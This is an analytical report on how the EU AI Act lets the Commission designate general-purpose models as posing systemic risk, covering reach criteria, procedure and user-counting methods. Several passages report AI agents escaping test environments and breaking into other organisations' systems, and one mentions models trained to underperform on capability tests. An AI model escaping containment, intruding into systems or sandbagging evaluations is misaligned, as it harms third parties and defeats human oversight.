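The European Commission has supported both sides of this question, but its July 2025 guidelines suggest that wide use alone is not enough. They describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and state that a model without high-impact capabilities presents no systemic risk. The Commission asks providers contesting the compute presumption for evidence such as benchmark results, parameter counts, training techniques and expected tool use, but not for user numbers. A provider with a mediocre model and a very large customer base could apparently rebut the presumption without reporting how many users it has.

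In the later section on designation, the Commission keeps the phrase "capabilities or an impact" and doesn't require the impact to come from frontier capabilities. It also reserves the right to designate a model after a successful rebuttal. Changed facts can't be the only reason for this, since the guidelines already require the provider to notify the Commission again when the facts change and allow the Commission to reverse its decision. A later designation would therefore presumably rest on something other than the capabilities already examined, and impact is the obvious candidate. However, the Commission doesn't draw this conclusion, and the passage is weak support for a legal theory.

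One can reconcile the two passages by reading the first as covering only models that enter the class through point (a). But the Commission's reasoning in that passage relies on the definition in Article 3(65), which is not limited to point (a). A provider resisting designation could quote that reasoning in court.

The question-and-answer document gives more support to designation by reach. Besides the sentence about reach and scaffolding, the European Commission writes that a model may pose systemic risks because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the internal market "for other reasons". It describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", citing the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which contains no such alternative. The wording is much closer to the classification rule in Article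 51(1)(b), which the Commission seems to have read into the definition.

In an earlier version, from December 2024, the European Commission gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as a third example of systemic risk, beside weapons development and loss of control. The Commission later dropped this example but kept the sentence about reach. Of the three examples, it best suited a widely used, unremarkable model. Removing it has no legal effect, since recital 110 still covers both discrimination and disinformation, but it makes the sentence about reach harder to apply.

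The European Commission's *General FAQ*, which accompanies the guidelines, repeats the broader view. It says that the power to designate accounts for models that may pose systemic risks below the compute threshold. This is only limited support, because a model below the threshold can still be at the frontier and have high-impact capabilities if its developer found a more efficient way to train it. The problem with the definition arises only for models that lack those capabilities.

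The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, also published an outside study on the subject, which does not represent the Commission's position. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) call it "legally feasible" to take reach into account. They cite in support recitals 110 and 111, the two criteria on users in Annex XIII, and the reference to reach in Article 3(65). They quote the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in that article but do not discuss them. They propose reach as one criterion among others and warn that using reach alone would widen the Act's focus beyond frontier models to widely used models with weaker capabilities.

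Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A model that slants its answers on a political question may have a small effect on each user but a large one on society if millions use it. They stress that any reasonably capable language model can do this. This is a good reason to regulate widely used models, but it also makes the legal argument harder, because a risk that any such model can create is hard to call specific to the most advanced ones.

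### What a court would have to decide

None of these opinions is final. If the Commission designated the older model and its provider challenged the decision, only the Court of Justice could settle the question. The provider would win on the first two readings of "specific" if the court applied the definition to every model in the class. The Commission could win on the third reading, provided it also proved an equivalent impact.

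The Commission could also argue, without relying on "specific", that point (b) extends the class by analogy. A model whose impact equals that of the most capable models would be treated as one of them, even if its risks would not meet the definition on their own. This reading gives "or an impact" a purpose and leaves the definition to govern the ordinary cases under point (a). The provider would answer that negotiators removed reach as a separate ground in December 2023, and that the Commission was trying to restore it through one surviving word. The provider could also ask which systemic risks it was supposed to mitigate.

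The argument by analogy is probably the Commission's best, since the alternative makes "or an impact" redundant. But the definition is also binding, and the Commission has relied on its narrow meaning in its own guidelines. A decision based on 50,000 business users and little else would be easy to challenge. The Commission's position would be much stronger if it could also show that the model was close to the frontier in a capability connected with the harm, such as writing persuasive text, because it could then defend the designation on capabilities as well as impact.

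## How designation works and whether it has been used

A provider can bring such a challenge only after the Commission has designated a model. The Commission has had the power to do so since 2 August 2025, but by early December 2026 it had not announced any designations. During the first year, it could not compel providers to hand over evidence, and the Act contains few rules on how the Commission should reach a decision.

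### Two powers to designate

Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives the Commission two separate powers to designate models. Under paragraph 1, it can designate a model that presents systemic risks if nobody has notified it of the model. Under paragraph 4, it can designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

A company that trains a model above the compute threshold without telling the Commission already has the duties of Article 55, so a decision under Article 52(1) only records the model's status. The provider of a popular model that is below the threshold and less capable than the most advanced models had nothing to notify, and a decision under Article 52(4) would create the extra duties.

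Paragraph 1 probably does not cover the popular model, although its wording, a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified", is broad enough to include it. The sentence is in a paragraph about the duty to notify, and paragraph 4 would serve little purpose if the Commission could use paragraph 1 for any model. The distinction matters to providers because only a designation under paragraph 4 gives them the right to ask for a reassessment. A provider that failed to notify also seems to lose its chance to rebut the presumption, since it has to present its arguments with the notification.

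### The scientific panel's alerts

The Act sets out no formal opening step when the Commission starts a designation on its own initiative, but qualified alerts from the scientific panel are subject to rules. The panel has 60 members, who serve for two years in a personal capacity. They may not be employees of a model provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the provider.

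Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete identifiable risk. This is odd, because a designation decides whether a model meets one of the conditions of Article 51. If a model stood out only for its 50,000 business users, the scientific panel would also have to identify a risk, such as a fault that affects thousands of firms at once. The restriction probably matters little in practice, since an alert that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 could still prompt the Commission to act on its own initiative.

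*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel prepares an alert. Members can start work on one whenever they choose. If at least three members ask, the chair may have hearings arranged, where companies that rely on a model could presumably give evidence. Sending the alert requires a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled.

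The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to either launch measures under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. These measures are information requests, evaluations, and requests that the provider reduce a risk or restrict or withdraw a model. They do not include designation. The Commission would presumably use its investigative powers first and then designate under Article 52(4), but the regulation has no rule or deadline for that later step.

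### Getting the evidence

The Commission needs user numbers to apply the reach criteria, and often only the provider has them. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, or other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The AI Office can begin with an informal dialogue. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

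This power is poorly suited to designating models by market reach. The provider of a model below the compute threshold has no duty that depends on how many businesses use the model, so the Commission does not obviously need that number to assess compliance. The provider could refuse to supply it for that reason. The Commission might reply that it cannot apply Article 52 without the number, but the wording of the power concerns the provider's conduct, not the classification of its model.

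A qualified alert removes much of this difficulty. Once the panel has sent one, Article 90(2) allows the Commission to use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which is broad enough to include a user count. The panel may be able to get data even before it votes. If at least a third of its members agree, the member in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to request information from a provider. The request must be necessary for one of the panel's tasks, and the AI Office may refuse it. According to the European Commission's page on the panel, those tasks include warning of systemic risks and advising on classification.

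The AI Office may also be unable to test a model that the European Commission is only considering for designation, unless there is an alert or a suspected breach. The Commission's *Article 92* page lists two purposes for an evaluation: checking a provider's compliance when documents are not enough, and investigating the risks of models "with systemic risk". A model under consideration is not yet in that class. Tests can't show how many firms use a model, but they could show that a widely used model is also close to the frontier, which would make a designation much easier to defend in court.

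### The decision and what follows

Article 52 sets no deadline for a designation and does not describe how the Commission should hear the provider first. However, Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page shows that the Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. That article requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a decision and normally to give the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand. If these rights extend to designations, as seems likely, a provider could use that time to dispute the count of its business users, for instance by showing that 8,000 of its 12,000 business accounts belong to a single group of companies.

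A provider may ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

A provider designated on 1 March 2027 could therefore apply for reassessment from 1 September. It might point out that half its customers had left, but if point (f) is read literally, closed accounts still count, so the presumption of a high impact on the market would remain. An argument that the Commission originally miscounted would not qualify as a new reason. The provider would have to take that argument to the EU courts, normally within two months of the decision.

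Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list covers all such models, including those that qualify through their training compute, so the Commission must publish it even if it never designates a model under Annex XIII.

### Detailed rules for evaluations and fines only

In July 2026, the Commission adopted procedural rules for its new enforcement powers, but they don't cover designation. Article 1 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) limits the rules to model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

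For an evaluation, the Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's parameters, the source code and the computers that run the model. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Before appointing an outside expert, it must consider any contracts between the expert and the provider over at least the previous 12 months. It may appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

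In fining proceedings, the Commission sends the provider preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, and its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the rest of the file in confidence. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

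A company facing a fine for a missing document thus has more detailed procedural rights than one about to become subject to all the duties of Article 55. This gap would matter most in a designation based on market reach, because a provider can dispute a user count in detail and there are no rules for settling the dispute.

### The record up to December 2026

The Commission's public statements on enforcement mention no designation, no use of the reach criteria and no qualified alert. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release of 30 July, describes the duties for the most advanced models, new channels for complaints and a scientific panel that had "recently held its first meeting". The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert but reports a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control over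 models, how far people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself.

The Commission also does not appear to have published the list that Article 52(6) requires, so outsiders have no official register of the models in the class. Its silence is still fairly good evidence that it has not designated any model, because it would have little reason to hide a first designation and the provider might well contest it. The silence is weaker evidence that there have been no alerts. The 2025 regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and the conclusions of its hearings, but does not expressly require it to publish alerts, so the AI Office could have received one and closed it without outsiders noticing.

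Some models may belong to the class even though the list is missing. Providers have had to notify the Commission of their most advanced models since August 2025. The Commission wrote in its questions and answers on enforcement that the AI Office had since received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. It called these dialogues its first tool of choice and said it might use formal powers if they were not enough.

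The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office expected companies to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, so the AI Office must have had its own unpublished working list of those providers. The questions are not public, and no public account of them mentions user numbers.

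A second set of requests concerned safety incidents in the summer, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This monitoring probably concerns misuse or dangerous behaviour rather than customer numbers.

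The Commission later asked for more detail on the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to a report relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this, partly because the Act has an exemption for research.

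In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. The Commission had not opened them yet, and a spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The planned investigations do not concern reach either. The break-ins happened during testing, and the organisations affected did not have to be customers of either company.

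### ESM3 and the definition of a general-purpose model

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) proposes designating a model below the compute threshold for reasons unrelated to its number of users. ESM3 is a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. Given part of what is known about a protein, such as some of its amino acids, its shape or its biological function, the model predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins. The paper argues that the duties of Article 55 should apply to ESM3 because it could also help someone develop a biological weapon.

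One analysis divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four easier. It bases these judgements on the model's documentation and does not test them by experiment. It acknowledges that other researchers consider today's biological tools unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

Qureshi and colleagues put ESM3's training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the compute threshold. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, but this is probably a mistake. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. With the 771 billion tokens they report, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the smallest version. For the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters,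 it gives about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, much closer to the reported figure.

They worry most about the smallest version because anyone can run it on their own machine, whereas the larger ones are available only through an interface with safety filters. But the smallest version's training compute, 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, is below even the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's working test for a general-purpose model.

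ESM3 is still a plausible candidate for designation under the Annex XIII criteria. Point (d) mentions biological sequences, and Qureshi and colleagues cite published work that presents ESM3 as state of the art in protein design. They do not rely on the reach criteria.

The main obstacle to designating ESM3 is the definition of a general-purpose AI model, because the Commission can designate only models that meet it. Developers can clearly build ESM3 into other software, as Article 3(63) requires. ESM3 also performs several tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure and generating new sequences, but all are within protein biology. The Act does not specify whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough. According to recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision (learning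 without human labels). That favours including ESM3, but recital 99 gives only examples involving text, audio, images and video.

The Commission's guidelines come close to excluding ESM3. ESM3 fails their indicative test because it produces protein sequences and structures rather than language. The Commission considers that no other type of output gives a model as wide a range of capabilities as language does. It also lists a model trained to simulate physical systems as an example of one that is not general-purpose.

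Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy. The Commission would first accept that ESM3 is general-purpose, on a broad reading of Article 3(63), and then designate it under Article 51(1)(b). The guidelines do not prevent this, since they call for case-by-case assessment, but Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to revise them as well. They also suggest that lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. Even designation would come late for the open version, because EvolutionaryScale cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

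The definition limits designation by reach in the same way. The Commission could not designate a model that only forecasts the weather, even if 200,000 European businesses registered to use it, which is 20 times the figure in point (f).

### Why the Commission has not used the power

The Commission has not said why it has designated no models. For the first year, a good explanation is that its powers were new. The scientific panel did not exist until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send a qualified alert before then, and the power to evaluate models began only in August, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* page notes. But this explains less about the months since, when the AI Office was able to send formal requests on other subjects.

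Designation would probably change nothing for the best-known models. The leading models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are almost certainly above the compute threshold and already subject to the extra duties, however many businesses use them. The Commission needs the reach criteria only for a popular model that is below the threshold and less capable than the most advanced models. This is probably the main reason it has not used them, although such a model may exist.

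The lack of user data makes it harder for the Commission to act, but the data may be missing partly because the Commission has not made collecting it a priority. The AI Office could ask providers for their number of business users during its informal dialogues, though there is no public sign that it has. The threshold of 10,000 is low enough that a popular service might exceed it on any reasonable method of counting.

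The Commission has a reason to avoid designating a model for its reach, because its own guidelines tie systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which makes such a designation legally doubtful. This doubt does not explain why the Commission has made no designations on the other criteria. For ESM3, the doubt is about whether the model is general enough to count as general-purpose, and the number of users would not affect that.

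Limited staff may have made all these problems worse. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office will probably investigate models that broke into other organisations' systems before it counts the customers of an ordinary chatbot.

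There has been little outside pressure to do otherwise. In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups sent EU leaders an open letter asking for full enforcement of the rules. Uuk writes that they wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers declare, with compute and evaluation results as examples, but not user numbers.

If the main reasons are that the AI Office's powers are new and it is short of staff, it will probably start asking providers below the compute threshold about their users once it has dealt with the incidents of 2026. If the Commission believes that the law does not allow designation by reach, or that every model that matters is already classified as posing systemic risk, it will have no reason to ask.

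## How users of a model could be counted

If the Commission asked providers about their users, it would first have to tell them what to count. In a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger and colleagues proposed that every company that gives large numbers of people access to a model report its number of users each month, and that the Commission add up the reports for each model. They wanted a method that companies could apply fairly easily.

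### People who use a model directly

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes a person who types a question into a chatbot, a developer whose program calls the model, and an employee who uploads a contract for analysis. It excludes people who read an article that the model wrote or receive an automated decision based on its output. If indirect exposure counted, almost every internet user would be within the reach of every major model, and the number would not help the Commission tell models apart.

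The definition suits the harm that most concerns them, a biased model gradually shifting its users' views, but it is less suited to other harms. For example, if one bank clerk uses a model to assess 3,000 loan applications, the definition counts only the clerk and not the applicants.

Most people use a model through a product, so the model's reach is the combined reach of all the products that use it. If a model runs in a chatbot, a travel app and a bank's internal assistant, the users of all three count. No single company knows that total, because the laboratory that runs the chatbot may count the travel app as just one customer.

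The proposal therefore requires the company that runs the service to report how many users it has, even if another company developed the model. Röttger and colleagues call the company running the service a "model provider", but under the Act the provider is normally the developer, so "host" is clearer. Hosts can be laboratories, cloud companies, app makers, or employers that run a model on an internal network.

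### Three numbers for each model

For each general-purpose model it offers, a host would report up to three numbers:

- registered users of a chat service or other user interface who sent the model more than N requests within a time T;
- for interfaces that people can use without registering, the number of IP addresses (which identify connections to the internet) that sent more than N requests within T;
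- users of an API who made more than N requests to the model within T.

Röttger and colleagues suggest one month for T. They leave N open but want it above one, to exclude one-off visits, and low enough to include casual users. If N were three, a person would have to ask at least four questions in March to count as a user for that month.

They consider the first number the most reliable, because a registered account usually belongs to one person and the host can fairly easily tell which users are in the EU. IP addresses are less accurate. One person may use several, and 2,000 people in one office may share an address. A virtual private network can also make a user in Madrid appear to be in New York.

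For APIs, they prefer counting users to counting access keys or requests. One user can create many keys, keys aren't tied to a particular model, and a single program can make millions of requests. But one API user may be a company whose app has a million users. They therefore treat the app maker as a host too, so that it reports how many people use its app.

### Adding up the reports

Each host would send the authority a monthly data file with one line per model, and the authority would add up the figures across hosts. Two thresholds would determine how much work this involves and which models it affects.

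The first is a reporting threshold based on how many people use any of a host's general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues prefer this to a test of revenue or staff because a small firm may serve many users. They expect a plausible threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of hosts to report. The authority could adjust it to cover, for example, 90% of all use or the 100 largest hosts. A host that crossed the threshold would keep reporting until it showed that it had fallen below it.

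The second is a "trigger" threshold, based on how many people use a model across all hosts. They suggest that reach might become relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users.

These are only expectations, because there is little public information on how many people use each model, and even less on how many do so in the EU. Under the proposal, hosts would therefore start reporting several months before the authority sets either threshold.

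### Why downloads and surveys are not enough

Anyone can look up how often people have downloaded an open model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, or how often they search for its name. Röttger and colleagues reject these figures, along with software developers' ratings, academic citations, news coverage and social media mentions. A person may download a model and never run it. None of these figures measures how many people in the EU used a model in a given month, or shows when use fell. Download figures don't exist for closed models, and a company could easily inflate some of the other figures.

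They also considered representative surveys, which would not depend on companies' cooperation. Their main objection is that most people know which chatbot they use but not which model answers them, while the Act's rules apply to models. The authority would also have to repeat a large survey in every member state often, perhaps monthly. These are good reasons to base the main count on something else, though a survey could still help to correct it.

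### Millions of people and 10,000 businesses

A threshold in the millions of people would be far below the Digital Markets Act's 45 million monthly end users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Comparing it with the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII(f) is harder because people and businesses are different units. A model used by 10,000 small firms with five users each would meet the presumption of high market impact with only 50,000 people. A companionship app with five million private users and no business customers would not meet it, despite being well above a threshold of one million people. The two thresholds would coincide at one million people only if each of the 10,000 businesses had 100 users.

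The monthly reports also wouldn't show whether a model meets the presumption, because the API figure includes researchers and hobbyists as well as businesses, and the interface figures don't separate work from private use. Hosts could add a fourth number, for business accounts established in the EU. This would probably take little extra work, since hosts often have tax numbers for the businesses they invoice, but it would miss people who use a personal subscription for work.

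### The counting rules of the Digital Markets Act

The European Union had already dealt with several of these problems in the annex to the Digital Markets Act. Under the annex, a company counts end users per month and business users per year. It starts with data from signed-in users, because this carries the least risk of counting someone twice for using a phone and a laptop. If people also use the service without signing in, the company must submit a second figure based on IP addresses, cookies or similar identifiers, as long as the service needs those identifiers anyway. Röttger and colleagues separate registered from unregistered users in much the same way.

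The company is responsible for avoiding overcounting and undercounting. It must explain its method, and must supply a different measure if the Commission doubts the first. If it can't measure precisely, it may give the best available approximation. The annex gives companies no legal basis for tracking users.

For virtual assistants, perhaps the closest type of service to a chatbot, only developers count as business users, and only if during the year they offered an application for the assistant or a function that makes an existing application accessible through it. A law firm that only asks the assistant questions does not count. The Spanish presidency similarly described business users as developers in October 2023.

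If the Commission borrowed this rule for the AI Act, far fewer businesses would count towards the 10,000. It doesn't have to borrow the rule, and it is not settled whether chatbots are virtual assistants under the Digital Markets Act. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus* reports that the Commission has committed to assessing whether some AI services should be classed as virtual assistants, or whether to open an investigation into a new category for them.

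### A worked example

Suppose 1.2 million people are registered users of a developer's chat service, and 4,000 businesses have API accounts for the same model. One of those businesses runs a language-learning app with 900,000 users, and 300,000 people use both the app and the chat service. Everyone is in the EU and sends enough requests to count.

Counting only API users gives 4,000, which treats the app and all its users as one user. Adding up the hosts' reports gives 1,200,000 + 4,000 + 900,000 = 2,104,000, which double-counts the 300,000 people who use both services. The number of distinct people is about 1,200,000 + 900,000 − 300,000 = 1.8 million, so the summed count is about 17% too high.

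Röttger and colleagues acknowledge double counting of this kind but expect its overall effect to be negligible. They are right about the app maker, which adds only one API user to the count of its own users. The overlap between services may matter more, at least near a threshold. If the threshold were two million people, this model would qualify on the summed count but not on the number of distinct people who use it.

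The Commission couldn't correct the error from the monthly totals, because it would need to know how many people use both services. The two companies could compare email addresses, but they would have to share personal data about more than a million people to improve a statistic. A survey would be a better way to estimate the overlap. People would only have to say which services they use, and the companies could state which model each service runs on.

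The summed count could also be too low. If each of the other 3,999 businesses ran an app with 500 users, almost two million more people would be using the model, but each app would probably fall below the reporting threshold. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large hosts to serve most users, which would make the undercount much smaller. Nobody has the data to check this yet, and small hosts wouldn't supply it under their proposal.

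Counting only business accounts, the model does not meet the 10,000-business presumption, although about 1.8 million people use it. But under the broadest reading of "business user", the total would reach 10,000 if 6,000 of the 1.2 million chat users, or one in 200, were freelancers who use the service for work. The developer may never have asked chat users what they use the service for.

### Open weights and resold access

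A developer that publishes its model's parameters doesn't know who runs the model. Under the proposal, each host reports separately, so the developer doesn't need to know. If 40 banks ran the same open model for 30,000 employees each, their reports would add up to 1.2 million users. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model only for themselves, because they expect too few of them to matter when the threshold is in the millions.

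Banks that use the model internally would be harder to identify than a popular public chatbot, because people outside a bank may not know which model its assistant uses. The authority would depend on companies that have never thought of themselves as AI providers to learn about the duty and come forward. A survey could also help if it went to companies instead of individuals, because the department that installed the model knows which one it is, while ordinary users may not.

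Access through cloud companies can also cause double counting. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from Anthropic. Amazon would report its own API users, and any app makers among them would report theirs. A business that buys access from both Amazon and Anthropic would be counted twice, whether the count covers all users or only business users. Double counting of businesses is easier to correct than double counting of people, because hosts could match companies by tax or registration number without exchanging data about individuals.

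### Which model answered

Some services automatically send easy requests to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a larger model. The host can tell from its records which model answered, but the user count still depends heavily on N. If N is five and the service sends 18 of a person's 20 monthly requests to the small model, the person counts as a user of that model but not of the large one. If the host changed its settings the next month to save money, hundreds of thousands of people might move from one model's count to the other's without noticing a difference.

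The authority could instead count a person as a user of every model that answered at least one of their requests. This would make the count less sensitive to the settings, but it would count someone who received a single answer from the large model the same as someone who relies on it every day. Hosts could also report the number of requests each model handled, which would at least reveal a sudden change in settings.

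A model's user count can also depend on whether its versions are counted separately. Röttger and colleagues give a single dated release, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, as an example of a model. The European Commission instead treats a provider's versions from one pre-training run as the same model, partly because techniques such as distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If four such versions each had 600,000 users, with no overlap, counting by release would keep every version below one million, while the Commission's approach would give 2.4 million.

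Under that approach, hosts couldn't just add up the versions' totals, because anyone who switched versions during the month would be counted twice. A host that didn't develop the model might also not know which releases came from the same pre-training run, so the developer would have to publish that information. If a model from a new pre-training run replaced the old one in a popular chatbot, the new model's count would lag at first, but monthly reports would bring it up to date within weeks.

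### Agents and shared accounts

Counting people works badly for AI agents, which may make thousands of requests without anyone typing a question. Suppose an insurer uses an agent to process claims from two million customers. The insurer counts as one API user, and the customers don't count because they only receive decisions. If the agent replaced a customer chatbot, the model's measured reach could fall from two million to one while its influence over customers grew. The count could also be too high if a company gave each of its 5,000 agents a separate account.

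The Commission can consider a model's autonomy under point (e) of Annex XIII, but that point covers what the model can do, not how many people its decisions affect. To count those people, the Commission would need a different measure, such as the number of customers whose claims an AI agent handles.

A firm whose 50 employees share one login counts as one registered user. That is correct for a count of businesses but too low for a count of people. To estimate the number of people, hosts could ask business customers how many employees have access, although some of those employees may never use the model.

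### Changes from month to month

Röttger and colleagues expect that a status based on reach would need regular reassessment, perhaps monthly, as models gain and lose users. If the threshold were two million users and a model had 2.2, 1.9, 2.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.9 million in six successive months, it would cross the threshold five times, and no provider could sensibly start and stop its risk assessments that often.

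The Act would prevent most of this, because a designation doesn't lapse after a single month of low user numbers and the provider has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The monthly figures could still be useful evidence if the Commission averaged them. In this example, the average is 2.05 million, so the model would qualify.

The Digital Markets Act also uses an average, taken over most of the financial year. A company may leave out an unforeseen peak or drop, but not one that recurs every year, such as a peak caused by an annual sale. If students stopped using a chatbot every July, the company would presumably have to include July in the average.

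### Staying below the threshold

A company that wants to avoid regulation may try to reduce its user count, sometimes by changing the service. In March 2024, Meta asked the European Commission to stop supervising Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods, under the Digital Markets Act, arguing that it had removed business users and reserved the service for consumers. The Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) records that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 yearly active business users in 2024, and that the Commission removed it from supervision in April 2025.

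Calling this gaming would be unfair if the businesses really had left. The same step might not help the provider of an AI model, because former business users still count under a literal reading of Annex XIII(f).

A provider could also lower the count without reducing use of the model by moving customers to a reseller, letting small firms use consumer subscriptions, or spreading users across several releases. The Digital Markets Act blocks one such method by barring companies from treating services of the same type as separate mainly because they have different web addresses or serve different places. The AI Act has no such rule for user counts, though the Commission's broad concept of a model partly prevents providers from splitting the count by release.

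### Whether the Commission can demand the reports

Röttger and colleagues do not address whether the Act permits the reporting they propose. It probably does not permit it for every host they want to include. According to the European Commission's page for Article 91, the Commission can request information only from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", even when the scientific panel asks it to make the request. A cloud company that resells someone else's model, or a bank that runs one internally, is not normally its provider.

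Formal requests are also poorly suited to permanent monthly reporting, because the Commission would have to justify each one separately. It may not be able to justify even one for a model below the compute threshold. In its first formal requests, in August 2026, the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

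Article 52(4) allows the Commission to specify the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. It could use such an act to define a business user, set N and the counting period, and say how to treat versions and resellers. A monthly duty on hundreds of hosts would go well beyond specifying a criterion and would probably require new legislation. Even a delegated act may not come soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission listed secondary legislation on the systemic-risk criteria among its lower priorities. It was unclear whether that ruled out adoption in 2026.

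In the meantime, the Commission could ask developers to volunteer how many business customers they have in the EU. Their answers would leave out resellers' customers and companies that host open models, but an incomplete count may be enough for a threshold as low as 10,000. If a developer's own records show 14,000 active business customers, all in the EU and unrelated to one another, the Commission doesn't need to count the rest. For a threshold in the millions of people, it would more often need other hosts' figures.

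## What compute thresholds and user counts each capture and miss

Training compute is indirect evidence of what a model can do, and a user count of how many people or firms its faults could affect. A model can be trained with a lot of compute but have few users, or the reverse, so the choice of measure affects which providers take on the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Even an exact user count is worth collecting only if it helps the Commission find risks that training compute does not reveal.

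### The case for training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend compute as the best available way to identify advanced models before release. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and outsiders could check a developer's reported compute against cloud companies' records without seeing the model. Large training runs are also expensive, so the duties fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

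There is good evidence that compute tracks capability on average. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute are better at predicting the next token, the task on which developers first train such models. Compute also helps predict average results across many tests, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. The Commission therefore can't conclude from a compute figure that a model can help with a particular kind of cyberattack, but it can use the figure to identify which models are worth testing for that. Heim and Koessler made much the same case in 2024, before models that reason at length while answering became common.

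The argument from cost has weakened. The Commission once estimated that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million. They also cite research finding that computation became about 1.35 times cheaper each year. At that rate the price halves roughly every 2.3 years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

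An alternative is to measure capabilities directly. One proposal in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* uses a statistical method to find the common pattern in many benchmark results and combine them into a single capability score. Such a score could identify a very capable model that took little compute to train. But nobody can calculate it until the model exists, and a developer who wanted to avoid the duties could train the model to do badly on the tests.

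### Efficiency, distillation and reasoning at run time

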